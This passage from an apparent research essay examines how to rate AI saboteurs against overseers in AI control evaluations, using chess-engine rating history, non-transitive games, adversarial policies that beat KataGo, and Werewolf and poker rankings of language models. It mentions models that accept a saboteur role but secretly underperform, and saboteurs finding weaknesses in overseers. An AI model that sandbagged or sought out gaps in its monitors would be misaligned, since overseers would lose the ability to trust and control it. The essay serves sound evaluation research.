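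Leaving the refused runs out is reasonable only if the model would have done as well in them as in the rest. Its true success rate could be anywhere from 42 percent, if it would have failed all 30, to 72 percent, if it would have succeeded in all 30. The results alone therefore allow any offset from 14 to about 235 points. A laboratory can narrow this range by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, if it has one, or by checking whether the model refuses some kinds of task more often than others.

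People who object to playing a saboteur mostly don't sign up, so their refusals never enter the human results. Excluding models' refusals therefore matches the human baseline more closely than including them. But this doesn't account for a model that accepts the role and then makes little effort, because its runs look like ordinary failures.

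## What chess shows about tying machine ratings to human ones

Chess programs don't refuse to play or secretly underperform, and the result of a game isn't disputed. Chess therefore avoids several difficulties of comparing human and AI saboteurs, and the one that remains is linking two pools of ratings. Chess players have worked on this problem since the 1980s.

### How programs got their own ratings

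The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) began rating chess programs, or engines, in 1984. Its games ran at tournament speed, with two hours for the first 40 moves. Two other lists, CCRL and CEGT, started in 2005, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. Their games are faster. Even on its slower list, CCRL allows only 15 minutes for every 40 moves, adjusted to the speed of one reference processor.

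SSDF calculated an engine's rating by putting its opponents' average rating and the points it had scored into Elo's formula. Laight (1999), in *Re*, a forum reply, quotes SSDF's explanation that this gives ratings valid only among computers. SSDF also had engines play several hundred tournament games against people, and used those people as anchors to set the level of the whole list. Even then, the list matched only Swedish ratings, and American ratings were about 50 points higher for the same strength.

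CCRL and CEGT fit all their ratings at once, choosing the values that best explain the recorded games, much as Zermelo did in 1928. Those games are all between engines, so they can't show where the ratings fall on a human scale, or even on another engine scale. In the forum discussion *Real engine ELO*, De Billoëz (2026) asked how the engine Stockfish 17.1 could have almost 3800 points on CCRL's list for blitz (very fast chess) but about 3600 on its list for slower games. John Kominek, who measures engines as a hobby, replied that the lists are two unconnected pools and that each ranks its own members accurately. An engine at one speed is in effect a different participant from the same engine at another speed, so the 200-point difference means nothing until some games are played between the two pools.

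A link between two rating scales can also rest on very little evidence. In 2020 the website Chess.com tied its engine ratings to CCRL's with one benchmarking tournament (*Chess.com Computer Ratings*, 2020). An engine called Ethereal had a performance rating of 3578 there, meaning that a player rated 3578 would be expected to get the same score. Chess.com derived all its other ratings from performances in that tournament, so an error in the link would have shifted them all.

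### Fifteen years of lowering the list

SSDF's games against humans repeatedly showed that its engines were rated too high. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* lists seven corrections to the ratings, all downward: 49 points in 1985 and then 23 more, about 20 in 1986, 3 in 1987, 18 in 1988, 70 in 1989 and 100 in 2000. They total more than 280 points, and if the errors had been random, some of the corrections would have been upward.

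Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, reprints SSDF chairman Thoralf Karlsson's explanation of the last adjustment to its computer rating list. The list's level had not changed since 1991 and was based on 337 games against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991, and SSDF had been unable to arrange more. By 2000 the best programs were clearly doing worse against people than their ratings implied, so SSDF compared the list with about 100 newer games and lowered the ratings by 100 points.

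Sampling error alone is too small to explain the correction. If the 337 games had split evenly between wins and losses, they would have fixed the level to within about 37 points, and 100 games would fix it to within about 68. The combined margin is about 77 points, less than the correction. Karlsson suggested that people had learned to play against computers, or that games among computers spread the ratings out, but said SSDF didn't know.

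Sonas explained the spreading in more detail. Faster hardware was adding about 40 points a year on SSDF's list, and better software about 30. Searching 17 moves ahead instead of 15 is a big advantage against another engine, because the deeper search finds everything the opponent's does and more. It matters less against a person, who isn't looking that far ahead anyway. Programmers could also buy a rival's old program and play thousands of games against it to find the holes in its prepared openings. The points they gained this way were worth much less against people.

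The results against people fit this account. Top engines' performance rating in games against humans rose from 2444 in 1995–1997 to 2647 in 1998–2000, but by only 62 points more in 2001–2003, while the best engines on SSDF's list in 2003 were about 200 points ahead of those from three years earlier. ChessBase reported in July 2003 that the top SSDF rating had passed 2800, a level that only two people, Garry Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik, had reached. Sonas thought it was a mistake to conclude that engines would dominate the best grandmasters, because players rated above 2550 were scoring as well against them as they had five years before.

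AI saboteurs don't play each other, so they can't gain points by exploiting an older rival. But a developer could train a model against the overseers in the pool, which would raise its rating by more than it improved its chances against an unfamiliar overseer. This is an inference from chess, though a fairly direct one.

SSDF's later record also shows how lopsided such a pool becomes. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) drew on 162,991 games by 435 computers. The 337 games that had once set the level would be about 0.2 percent of that total.

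### Points of different sizes

Subtracting 100 from every rating corrects the offset but doesn't change the gaps between ratings. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that these gaps were the real problem, because SSDF rated its best programs too high in human terms and its worst ones too low. He proposed replacing the 400 in Elo's formula with a number between 200 and 300 for games between computers, and estimating the exact figure from human games at both ends of the list. With 250, a 64 percent score would imply a rating gap of about 62 points instead of 100. Educational testers use a similar method, linear linking, to correct a stretched scale.

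The program used to calculate ratings can also change how far apart they are. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, the grandmaster and engine developer Kaufman noted in 2020 that the CCRL and CEGT lists roughly agreed near 3500 points. But for engines at the level of strong amateurs, around 2100 to 2400, CCRL's ratings were 200 to 250 points higher. He attributed the difference to the lists' software, as CCRL used BayesElo and CEGT used Ordo.

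Players in the same discussion tried to settle which list was more realistic by recalling old matches. In 2001 the engine Rebel Century drew a four-game match, with two wins each, against Loek van Wely, who was rated 2714. CCRL rated the engine 2543 and CEGT rated it 2379. The result fits CCRL's rating better, but four games are too few to rule out CEGT's, because two wins and two losses have a 95 percent margin of about 340 points either way and CEGT's rating is 335 points below van Wely's.

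Most of the disagreement came from how draws were treated. BayesElo includes a setting for how likely a draw is between equal players, and CCRL had left it at an old default from when engines drew less often. In January 2024 CCRL began estimating the setting from its own games. Vanthoor (2024), in *CCRL rating list*, noticed that many engines in the middle and lower parts of the blitz list had dropped by about 120 points, and CCRL's testers confirmed that the spread was now similar to Ordo's. The change made Kaufman's gap out of date, and it would have made any published table for converting CCRL ratings to human ones wrong, even though no engine had changed. How control evaluations treat runs in which nothing happens could shift ratings in the same way.

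A recent attempt to link engine and online ratings shows a much larger stretch. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates engines from controlled matches, and its maintainers also run engines as bots on Lichess, a website where millions of people play. From 13 bots, they estimate

$$\text{Lichess rating} \approx \frac{\text{index rating}}{1.8225} + 987.$$

A lead of 100 points on the index is therefore worth about 55 on Lichess. Under Elo's formula, the predicted score is 64 percent for a 100-point lead and 58 percent for a 55-point lead. The table applies the conversion to seven of the bots.

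| Bot (engine) | Index, blitz | Converted to Lichess | Actual Lichess blitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCI-0 (random moves) | 0 | 987 | 446 |
| CCI-7 (Stockfish) | 1427 | 1770 | 1685 |
| CCI-2 (Zeppelin) | 2217 | 2203 | 1961 |
| ZlomenyMesic (Kreveta) | 2228 | 2209 | 2257 |
| CCI-4 (Sykora) | 2484 | 2350 | 2521 |
| CCI_Bot (Anodos) | 2547 | 2385 | 2311 |
| CCI-6 (Stockfish) | 3582 | 2952 | 2981 |

The line follows the general trend from about 1400 upward but misses the random mover by more than 500 points. It also fits individual bots poorly. Zeppelin and Kreveta are 11 points apart on the index and 296 apart on Lichess. Anodos is 63 points ahead of Sykora on the index but 210 behind on Lichess, so no conversion that preserves the index's order could reproduce both bots' Lichess ratings.

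The maintainers consider the data consistent enough for a mapping, but they see several reasons for caution and have not yet applied one. A bot's Lichess rating may also be only weakly tied to human ratings, even though the pool contains millions of people. In a discussion with Kaufman (2021), in *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, the programmer of the engine Zahak said that bots there get their ratings mostly from playing other bots, because people usually play them in casual games. Zahak was rated about 2400 on Lichess and 3270 on CCRL.

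### A chain that went wrong

When few games directly connect one part of a rating pool to another, its ratings depend on a chain of comparisons. Kominek built such a chain in January 2023, limiting how many positions engines could examine per move so that he could strengthen them in equal steps. Up to 262,144 positions, each engine played all the others within about 1000 points of it. Above that, through eleven more doublings of the limit, each version of Stockfish played only against itself with higher or lower limits.

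Stockfish 10 and 11 passed 4000 points and were still rising, while versions 12 to 15.1 leveled off near 3600. By those ratings, Stockfish 10 should score more than 90 percent against version 15.1 at the largest budget, but Kominek was certain that the newer version would crush it.

The problem was that the steps measured different things for different versions of Stockfish. Stockfish 10 and 11 evaluate positions with hand-written rules, and with more time each version kept exploiting mistakes that it made with less. The newer versions use a neural network and can always draw some of the games, however strong the opponent. Measurement error in the individual steps was too small to be the problem. The last step for Stockfish 11 was a match of 648 games, enough to measure the gap between the two budgets to within about 13 points. Independent errors of that size in all eleven steps would add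 up to only about 43 points.

Draws limit the rating gap. If an engine can force draws in half of its games, no opponent can score more than 75 percent against it, which corresponds to a lead of about 191 points. Newer versions stop gaining points against weaker copies of themselves because those copies are already hard to beat. Older versions gain more in the chain because their weaker copies are easy to exploit.

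The chain even put neighboring versions in the wrong order. It placed Stockfish 10 above Stockfish 11 at the top, but when Kominek later had them play each other at the largest budget, version 11 won 123 games, drew 475 and lost 50, a lead of about 39 rating points.

A laboratory could easily build a similar chain by testing each new model only alongside the previous one, against the current overseers, with human ratings linked directly only to the earliest model. More runs within each step would shrink the reported margin of error but not improve the comparison with people. Kominek's remedy was to keep strong connections between versions, both upward and downward. For saboteurs, this would mean running new models against some old overseers and, more expensively, bringing people back to face the new ones.

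### Playing without a rook

Chess engines became so strong that playing humans on equal terms stopped being useful for calibrating their ratings. The last major match on equal terms was Kramnik's loss to Deep Fritz in 2006. Giving the engine a handicap produces both wins and losses again, and both are necessary to calculate a finite rating.

*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, by the developers of Leela Chess Zero, describes an event on November 29, 2025, where strong players faced versions of this neural-network engine trained to play with pieces missing. In 31 games, Leela started without a rook. The human players each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at blitz speed against up to 12 of them at once. Prize money for wins and draws was meant to make the players take the games seriously.

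Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. Its score of 71 percent corresponds to a lead of 155 points, which gives a performance rating of 2321. With only 31 games, the 95 percent margin of error is about 112 points either way, and it should be somewhat wider because only 17 people shared the 31 games.

Leela's performance rating also depended on which people it played. It was 2417 against titled players, but the remaining 14 games imply only about 2210. The developers explain that Leela plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50 percent at the handicap, so it often allows an early draw when the opening goes badly. Weaker players take that draw instead of playing on as stronger ones do.

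Sonas (2003) had reported a similar pattern in ordinary games two decades earlier, in *Computers vs computers and humans*. The strongest engines did worse than expected against people rated more than 100 points below them and better than expected against players above 2600. The engine Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10 in each of two tournaments in Argentina. Its performance rating was about 2740 against a field averaging 2445, but 2620 against a field 120 points weaker. An engine's human rating therefore depended on which humans it played, even though all of them were on one official scale. The problem is more extreme in Go, where programs far above human level have lost to much weaker opponents.

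### What thinking time is worth

The same rook-handicap bot had played blitz against grandmasters in the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds per move. It won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against an average rating of 2714, which gives a performance rating of 2909. That is 588 points above its performance rating in Jerusalem. Leela played at blitz speed both times, so its developers attribute the difference to how long the humans had to think. They note that the gap between blitz and slow chess is usually estimated at closer to 500 points, and suggest that handicaps make it larger.

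In a 60-move game, the grandmasters would have had 5 minutes each and the players in Jerusalem 120, or 24 times as long. If the whole 588-point gap came from time, each doubling of the time would be worth about 128 points. But the two groups of opponents also differed by almost 550 points in average rating, and Leela does better against stronger players when the time limit is the same, which probably explains some of the gap.

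The players in Jerusalem may also have been better than their ratings. Twelve of the 17 were aged 12 to 23, and young players' ratings often lag behind their improvement. If the field was underrated by 100 points, Leela's performance would be 2421 and the gap would shrink to 488. In a side event where Leela played without its two knights, it won one game, drew three and lost one, for a performance of 1743. Three of those games were against players aged 12 or 13, and one draw followed a computer crash. The developers think the fair figure against established adults is closer to 2000.

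A better test of thinking time would have the same people play the same bot at several speeds, and a later challenge came closer to this. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman describes games in which Leela gave up its queen for the opponent's knight. International masters and grandmasters first played with three minutes each, and most then switched to three minutes plus one second per move. Leela's performance was more than 100 points higher at the faster speed. The games usually ran to over 70 moves, so the extra second per move gave the human players more than a minute of additional time. Most of the slower games came after the players had practiced at the faster speed, which accounts for part of the change.

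The challenge also shows how much depends on which human scale one picks. From the slower games alone, Kaufman calculated these performance ratings for the bot:

| Human scale | Leela's performance |
|---|---|
| International federation (FIDE), slow chess | 2614 |
| FIDE blitz | 2582 |
| Lichess blitz | 2860 |
| Chess.com blitz | 3036 |

The bot and the games are the same in every row, but the highest figure exceeds the lowest by 454 points. The official scale is not always reliable either. *Sonas Final Report as of 11 JAN 2024* (Sonas, 2024) showed that FIDE's ratings had become too spread out, and the federation later reformed them. Saying that an AI saboteur performs at a human level of 1800 would be similarly incomplete without specifying the group of people, the time they had and the pool that produced their ratings.

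Handicaps also have a drawback. The rating of 2321 belongs to Leela without a rook, and the Jerusalem games don't show how many rating points the rook would add. Control evaluations mostly avoid this problem because a laboratory can make the overseer stricter instead of weakening the model.

### Rating language models through Stockfish

General-purpose language models play chess much worse than engines, so they can still win and lose against weakened engines. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had each pair of 11 models play 40 games. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model and set the rating of the weakest player, DeepSeek V3.2, to zero. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 1325 points (95 percent interval 1217 to 1428). That gap implies odds of about 2,000 to 1, which 40 games can't measure, so the estimate depends mostly on games involving the models ranked between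 the two.

To relate this scale to an outside one, the researchers also had models play Stockfish at several of its skill levels, took the levels' approximate CCRL ratings and interpolated between them. They warn that the result is less reliable outside the range of those levels. CCRL also rates only engines, so converting the result to a human rating requires another link, with all the problems of level and stretch that SSDF faced.

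Stockfish's 21 skill levels are also odd anchors. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) explains that lowering the level makes the engine pick inferior moves at random more often, rather than look less far ahead. The levels are unevenly spaced, with level 0 at about 1320 points, level 1 at 1468 and level 5 at 2204. These values all change with the hardware, the version and the time limit, so *Mixture of Masters* treats them as approximate.

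A person rated 1320 loses in other ways, for example by missing a plan or misjudging an endgame. A language model might be good at punishing random blunders but bad at countering a steady human plan. Its rating against Stockfish would then overstate its strength against people. This would be differential item functioning in the anchor, and only games against people would reveal it. Language models, unlike engines, also propose illegal moves. In Game Arena, a model that proposed four in a row lost the game, and some weaker models needed more than ten retries to finish one. A low rating there partly reflects trouble keeping track of the board.

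*LLM CHESS* (2025) links model ratings to human ones more directly. It has models play the engine Dragon 1, which has an estimated Chess.com rating for each skill level. By these estimates, only one of the 2025 models it tested, o3 at its low setting, was better than the average Chess.com user, whose rating was 611. The comparison is only as accurate as the estimates.

AI agents can be much further off when they calibrate their own work. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, had coding agents write chess engines in 17 programming languages. The agents estimated their engines' strength from matches against reference opponents. Their estimates were generally 200 to 1,100 points higher than those from an independent assessment against five calibrated opponents. The agents had played too few games against each opponent, and the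 games were too fast for the engines to search properly. The agents also used these estimates to decide when to stop improving the engine, so they stopped too early.

### From chess to saboteurs

Chess has had nearly ideal conditions for tying machine ratings to human ones. The rules stay the same, each game has a clear result, and engines can play around the clock. A tester can also keep an old engine and run it again decades later. An overseer, however, may depend on a commercial model that its developer withdraws. Game Arena already faces this problem with its players, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues note that retired models can break up the network of matches a rating scale depends on. A laboratory that wants lasting anchors would need overseers whose models it can store and run itself. The anchors should also include both lenient and strict overseers, since in Argentina and Jerusalem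 an engine's rating depended on how strong its opponents were.

A laboratory could reproduce the human games more closely than any other part of the chess approach. At two hours a run, matching the 337 games behind SSDF's old level would take 674 hours of human runs, which a laboratory could manage once. But that level became unreliable within nine years, while engines on SSDF's list were gaining about 70 points a year. AI models are improving so quickly that the human runs might need repeating every year or more often.

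An error as large as SSDF's last correction would matter for a safety decision about a single model. SSDF's errors all made machines look stronger against people than they were, and in a control evaluation, overrating the AI would be the cautious mistake. Errors in saboteur ratings might not go in the same direction, because the causes in chess were specific to engines that play one another.

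## Whether covert skill fits a single order

A better link can correct the level or spacing of a rating list, because neither error changes the order of its members, but no link can help if the results don't fit any single order. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, a pattern called non-transitivity. If saboteurs and overseers have strengths and weaknesses of this kind, whether a person or an AI model is the more capable saboteur may depend on the overseer.

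### Three players in a circle

Suppose A beats B in 90 percent of games, B beats C in 90 percent and C beats A in 90 percent. Each player wins half its games overall. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that fitted Elo ratings must reproduce every player's total score. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives all three the same rating and predicts 50 percent for every game. Each prediction is off by 40 percentage points, and more games won't reduce the error.

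A 90 percent score corresponds to a lead of 382 Elo points. If A leads B by 382 and B leads C by 382, A should lead C by 763 and win almost 99 percent of their games, but A wins only 10 percent of them. The three leads around the circle add up to 1,145 points, whereas under any set of ratings they must add up to zero.

Saboteurs face only overseers, so there can't be a cycle of three in which each usually beats the next. The shortest cycle has four steps: saboteur 1 usually gets past overseer A, A usually stops saboteur 2, saboteur 2 usually gets past overseer B, and B usually stops saboteur 1. Saboteur 1 therefore does better than saboteur 2 against A but worse against B. Here is an invented example, with each saboteur's lead over each overseer in Elo points.

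| Pairing | Success rate | Actual lead | Lead from ratings alone | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteur 1, overseer A | 81% | +250 | +150 | +100 |
| Saboteur 1, overseer B | 43% | −50 | +50 | −100 |
| Saboteur 2, overseer A | 43% | −50 | +50 | −100 |
| Saboteur 2, overseer B | 57% | +50 | −50 | +100 |

Saboteur 1 averages 100 points more than saboteur 2, so its rating is 100 points higher. But against overseer B, saboteur 2 is 100 points ahead. The order can reverse in this way between people and models as groups, but also between two people or two models.

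### Splitting results into ratings and cycles

The last two columns of the table follow a method from Balduzzi and colleagues. For players who meet each other, let $A_{ij}$ be the log-odds that *i* beats *j*. Then

$$A_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + \tilde{A}_{ij},$$

where $r_i$ is the average of *i*'s log-odds against everyone in the pool. This average serves as the rating, and the remainder $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ is the cyclic part. The cyclic part is zero for every pair only if $A_{ij} + A_{jk} + A_{ki} = 0$ for every three players. For agents facing tasks, the method subtracts each agent's average skill and each task's average difficulty, and whatever remains is the part that ratings can't explain. Balduzzi and colleagues apply this version to raw scores, but log-odds suit saboteurs better.

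They also extended Elo's formula to predict the cyclic part. In multidimensional Elo, each player has a rating *r* and *k* pairs of further numbers, *a* and *b*:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\Big(r_i - r_j + \sum_{m=1}^{k} (a_{im} b_{jm} - b_{im} a_{jm})\Big),$$

where σ is the logistic curve. Swapping *i* and *j* reverses the sign of everything inside the brackets, so the two players' chances still add up to 1. With *k* = 1, the extra numbers place each player at a point on a plane. For the three players in a circle, the points sit at equal distances around the origin at a radius of about 1.59. The extra term for each pair is then 1.59² × sin 120°, or about 2.2, which is the log-odds of 90 percent. The ratings stay equal, but all three predictions are now correct.

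Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on eight Go programs, seven of them versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. Three of the eight formed a cycle, in which each program usually beat one of the other two and lost to the other. One was a version with AlphaGo's value network, which judges positions; another was a version with its policy network, which proposes moves; and the third was an older program called Zen.

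| Pairing | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. The extended formula's improvement over Elo is less impressive than it looks, because the formula fits up to 24 parameters to only 28 pairings among eight programs.

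Cycles also make ratings depend on who else is in the pool. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99 percent of the time, and someone adds an exact copy of C. B now nearly always beats two opponents, and A nearly always loses to two. If ratings are based on average log-odds, B moves 400 points ahead of A, although neither has changed. A laboratory could distort its ratings in the same way by testing saboteurs against four variants of one overseer and a single version of another.

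To prevent this, Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which rates everyone against the mix of players that no other mix beats on average. Copies of a player then share one player's weight. The researchers applied the method to 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. The human tied for first place, and the researchers concluded that the usual average had favored machines because the set contained too many games that suited machines. A tie is partly built into the method, since every agent in the chosen mix gets the same score, and the machines date from 2018 or earlier. But whether the machines or the human came out ahead depended on how the researchers weighted the games.

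### An order without equal steps

Results can fit a single order without fitting Elo ratings. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, 2022) call a game fully transitive if, whenever *i* usually beats *j* and *j* usually beats *k*, *i* usually beats *k*. Elo ratings also require the log-odds of *i* beating *k* to equal the log-odds of *i* beating *j* plus the log-odds of *j* beating *k*.

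A Bradley-Terry fit can put players in the wrong order even when the right order is clear. Suppose player 1 beats each of the other two in 55 percent of games, and player 2 beats player 3 in 95 percent. The right order is 1, 2, 3, because each player wins most games against those below. But if all pairs play equally often, player 1 wins 55 percent of games overall and player 2 wins 70 percent. The fit therefore puts player 2 about 77 Elo points ahead of player 1 and predicts that player 2 will win 61 percent of the games between them, when the true figure is 45 percent.

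So a saboteur who beats weak overseers very reliably can end up with a higher rating than one who does better against the strict overseer that matters. Bertrand and colleagues' solution is to give each player a second number, *v*, for consistency:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(v_i v_j (u_i - u_j)\big).$$

A player with a high *v* beats weaker opponents more reliably and loses to stronger ones more reliably. This parameter works much like the slope in an item response model. The general formula also allows negative values of *v*, which let it represent cycles.

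They fitted it to more than 4.7 million games between strong players on Lichess and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Among pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the fit was fully transitive. StarCraft looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs who had played more than 200 games. This is some of the best evidence that human skill can fit one order. But it comes from open contests in which both sides have the same goal, whereas in a control evaluation the saboteur acts covertly and the two sides have different goals.

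A laboratory would also want to know how sure it can be that an order exists. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, estimate the cyclic part together with its uncertainty. Their model writes the log-odds for all pairs as

$$M = Gs + C^{\top}\Phi + X^{\top}\beta.$$

The first term contains the differences between ratings *s*, the second contains the cycles, and the third contains the effects of known features of each pairing. Eight players need only 7 independent ratings but up to 21 numbers for the cycles, so the model initially assumes that most of the cyclic part is close to zero and makes it larger only where needed to fit the results.

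The output includes the probability that the players fit an order at each of three levels. Suppose *i* beats *j* and *j* beats *k*, each at least half the time. At the weak level, *i* beats *k* at least half the time. At the moderate level, *i* beats *k* at least as often as the lower of the other two rates. At the strong level, *i* beats *k* at least as often as the higher of the two. Bradley-Terry ratings imply the strong level. The three players with rates of 55 and 95 percent meet the moderate level but not the strong one.

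Okahara and colleagues report that the model gave accurate results in simulations, and they applied it to two sets of data on dominance among animals. The model would need adapting for saboteurs, because it is designed to find cycles among three players and leaves out ties. But its third term could be useful in a control evaluation. For example, the term could include whether an AI saboteur and its overseer come from the same developer, which might explain part of an apparent cycle.

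### Where cycles are most common

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and width represents the amount of cycling at that strength, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The shape is narrow at the bottom, widest around the middle and narrow again at the peak. Players of middling skill have distinct styles that counter one another, whereas the strongest players have few weaknesses left to exploit.

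Part of their case is a proof that very long cycles exist. If each player can send the other *n* bits of information through its moves before the result is settled, the game contains a cycle of at least 2ⁿ strategies. For Go, *n* is at least 1,000. No real player would use the strategies in the proof, though. Each one uses its early moves to announce an identity number, then wins or loses on purpose according to a fixed table.

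Czarnecki and colleagues also ran experiments. For each of several games, they created about 1,000 agents from standard search programs, varying how far the agents looked ahead and including some that tried to lose. They found the mix of agents that no other mix could beat, removed its members as one cluster, and repeated the process on the rest. A large cluster means many agents with no clear order among them. The clusters were largest among agents of middling strength. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), so it isn't limited to search programs.

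If covert skill has this shape, one scale would work best for very capable saboteurs, the ones that matter most for safety. But Czarnecki and colleagues found exceptions, such as Blotto, a game in which both sides secretly divide their forces among several battlefields. In Blotto, the clusters keep growing as play improves, because any predictable division loses to some other one. An overseer that can't check everything also has to divide its attention, and a saboteur gains if it can predict how. This analogy is an inference, but it suggests that control evaluations could have more cycling at the top than chess does.

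### Superhuman programs and weak opponents

Even in Go, being far above human level does not rule out cycles. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The table shows the opponent's win rate by the number of positions KataGo examined before each move.

| Positions per move | Games | Opponent's wins |
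|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. The program they trained to beat it scores 97.3 percent against KataGo, which corresponds to a lead of about 620 rating points, but loses to amateurs. A rating based only on its games against KataGo would make it the strongest Go player in the world by a wide margin, while a rating based on its games against amateurs would put it below most of them.

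People could do it too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the opponent's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the same weakness to beat KataGo and four other strong programs.

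Repairs to KataGo worked only for a while. When the researchers added a simple fixed rule to KataGo, their first opponent lost all 1,000 games, but they then trained the opponent in the table, which beat KataGo with or without the rule. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began including positions that exposed the weakness in 0.08 percent of its training games. By May 2023, the opponent won none of 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against the same version when that version examined 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5 percent of 40 games when it examined 100,000. The further training used about half as much computing as training the original opponent had, so the repairs did at least increase the computing needed to exploit the weakness.

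The opponent had advantages that an ordinary saboteur might lack. It could query KataGo's network freely during training, and its training used about 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's. It won only 6.1 and 3.5 percent of its games against two other superhuman programs that it hadn't trained against.

Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before their program found it. Once people had examples to study, they quickly learned to use it. This suggests that human saboteurs could test an overseer for years and miss a weakness that a model with enough practice would find.

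An overseer's average rating doesn't show how badly it can fail. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) treats the results of opponents trained specifically to beat a program as a lower bound on its exploitability, which is how much it loses in the worst case compared with ideal play. An overseer would likewise need a separate worst-case figure alongside its rating.

### Eight models, one order

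The closest large test of covert skill uses Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. In September 2026, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published an analysis of 31,472 games among eight AI models. Each game had eight players: two werewolves, a seer who can learn other players' roles, a doctor who can protect them, and four villagers. For every pair of models, the researchers counted how often each had the better result in games they both played.

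The researchers found no cycles among the eight models. Each model had the better head-to-head record against every model ranked below it, from Gemini 3 Pro Preview in first place to GPT-5 mini in last. Elo ratings, two methods borrowed from elections and the researchers' own game-theoretic rating all gave the same order. The top three were close, however, with second and third place only two Elo points apart.

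Smaller samples contained more cycles. Random samples as large as the full set contained an average of 0.047 cycles, compared with about 2 in samples of 1,000 games. Chance alone can therefore produce cycles in a small study, and even 1,000 runs would be a lot for a control evaluation with human saboteurs. A few cycles in such an evaluation would be weak evidence against a single order.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues still rate each role separately, because a raw win rate mixes a model's skill with its luck in drawing roles, and the two sides don't have equal chances. When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight seats, the villagers' side won 73 percent of games under the standard rules and 57 percent under the adjusted rules that Game Arena adopted. Models can also be weaker in particular roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning both did worse as the seer, who has to share private information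 without drawing suspicion.

The researchers' rating starts with each model's win rate in each role. It then treats evaluation as a game among three imaginary players. Two choose models and try to get the higher win rate in a given role, while the third chooses roles that separate the two models as much as possible. A model's final rating is its average win-rate margin across the opponents and roles the players choose. Roles in which all the models do equally well, or in which the results are mostly noise, have little influence.

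The werewolf results would be the most useful for judging saboteurs, because werewolves have to pursue a hidden goal without being noticed. The test for cycles combined all the roles, so it doesn't show whether the models would fall into a single order as werewolves alone. It also tested only the order, and by Bertrand and colleagues' distinction, eight models can fit an order perfectly even if the gaps in skill between them aren't additive.

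Teams were harder to rank than individual models. The researchers tried to rank all 28 possible two-model teams, but they had no games for 48 percent of the comparisons between teams, and the top three teams tied under one method. This difficulty would matter for control evaluations in which several saboteurs work together.

### A different order in each game

The neat order in Werewolf did not carry over to poker. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten models play two-player Texas Hold'em, with 20,000 hands for each pair. The models played each deal twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. The table gives the ranks of the eight models that played all three games.

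| Model | Chess (of 11) | Werewolf (of 8) | Poker (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

Among these eight models, the rank correlation is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, 0.21 between Werewolf and poker, and 0.02 between chess and poker. Eight models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but bad luck alone does not explain Gemini 3 Pro's fall from first to eighth at poker. Over 180,000 hands, it lost 15 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, with a 95 percent interval from 11 to 19. It folded more often than any other model when an opponent raised, and such caution loses chips when there are only two players.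 A second version of the chess test, which started from 20 common openings, changed the order much less, with Gemini 3 Pro second, 10 points behind the leader.

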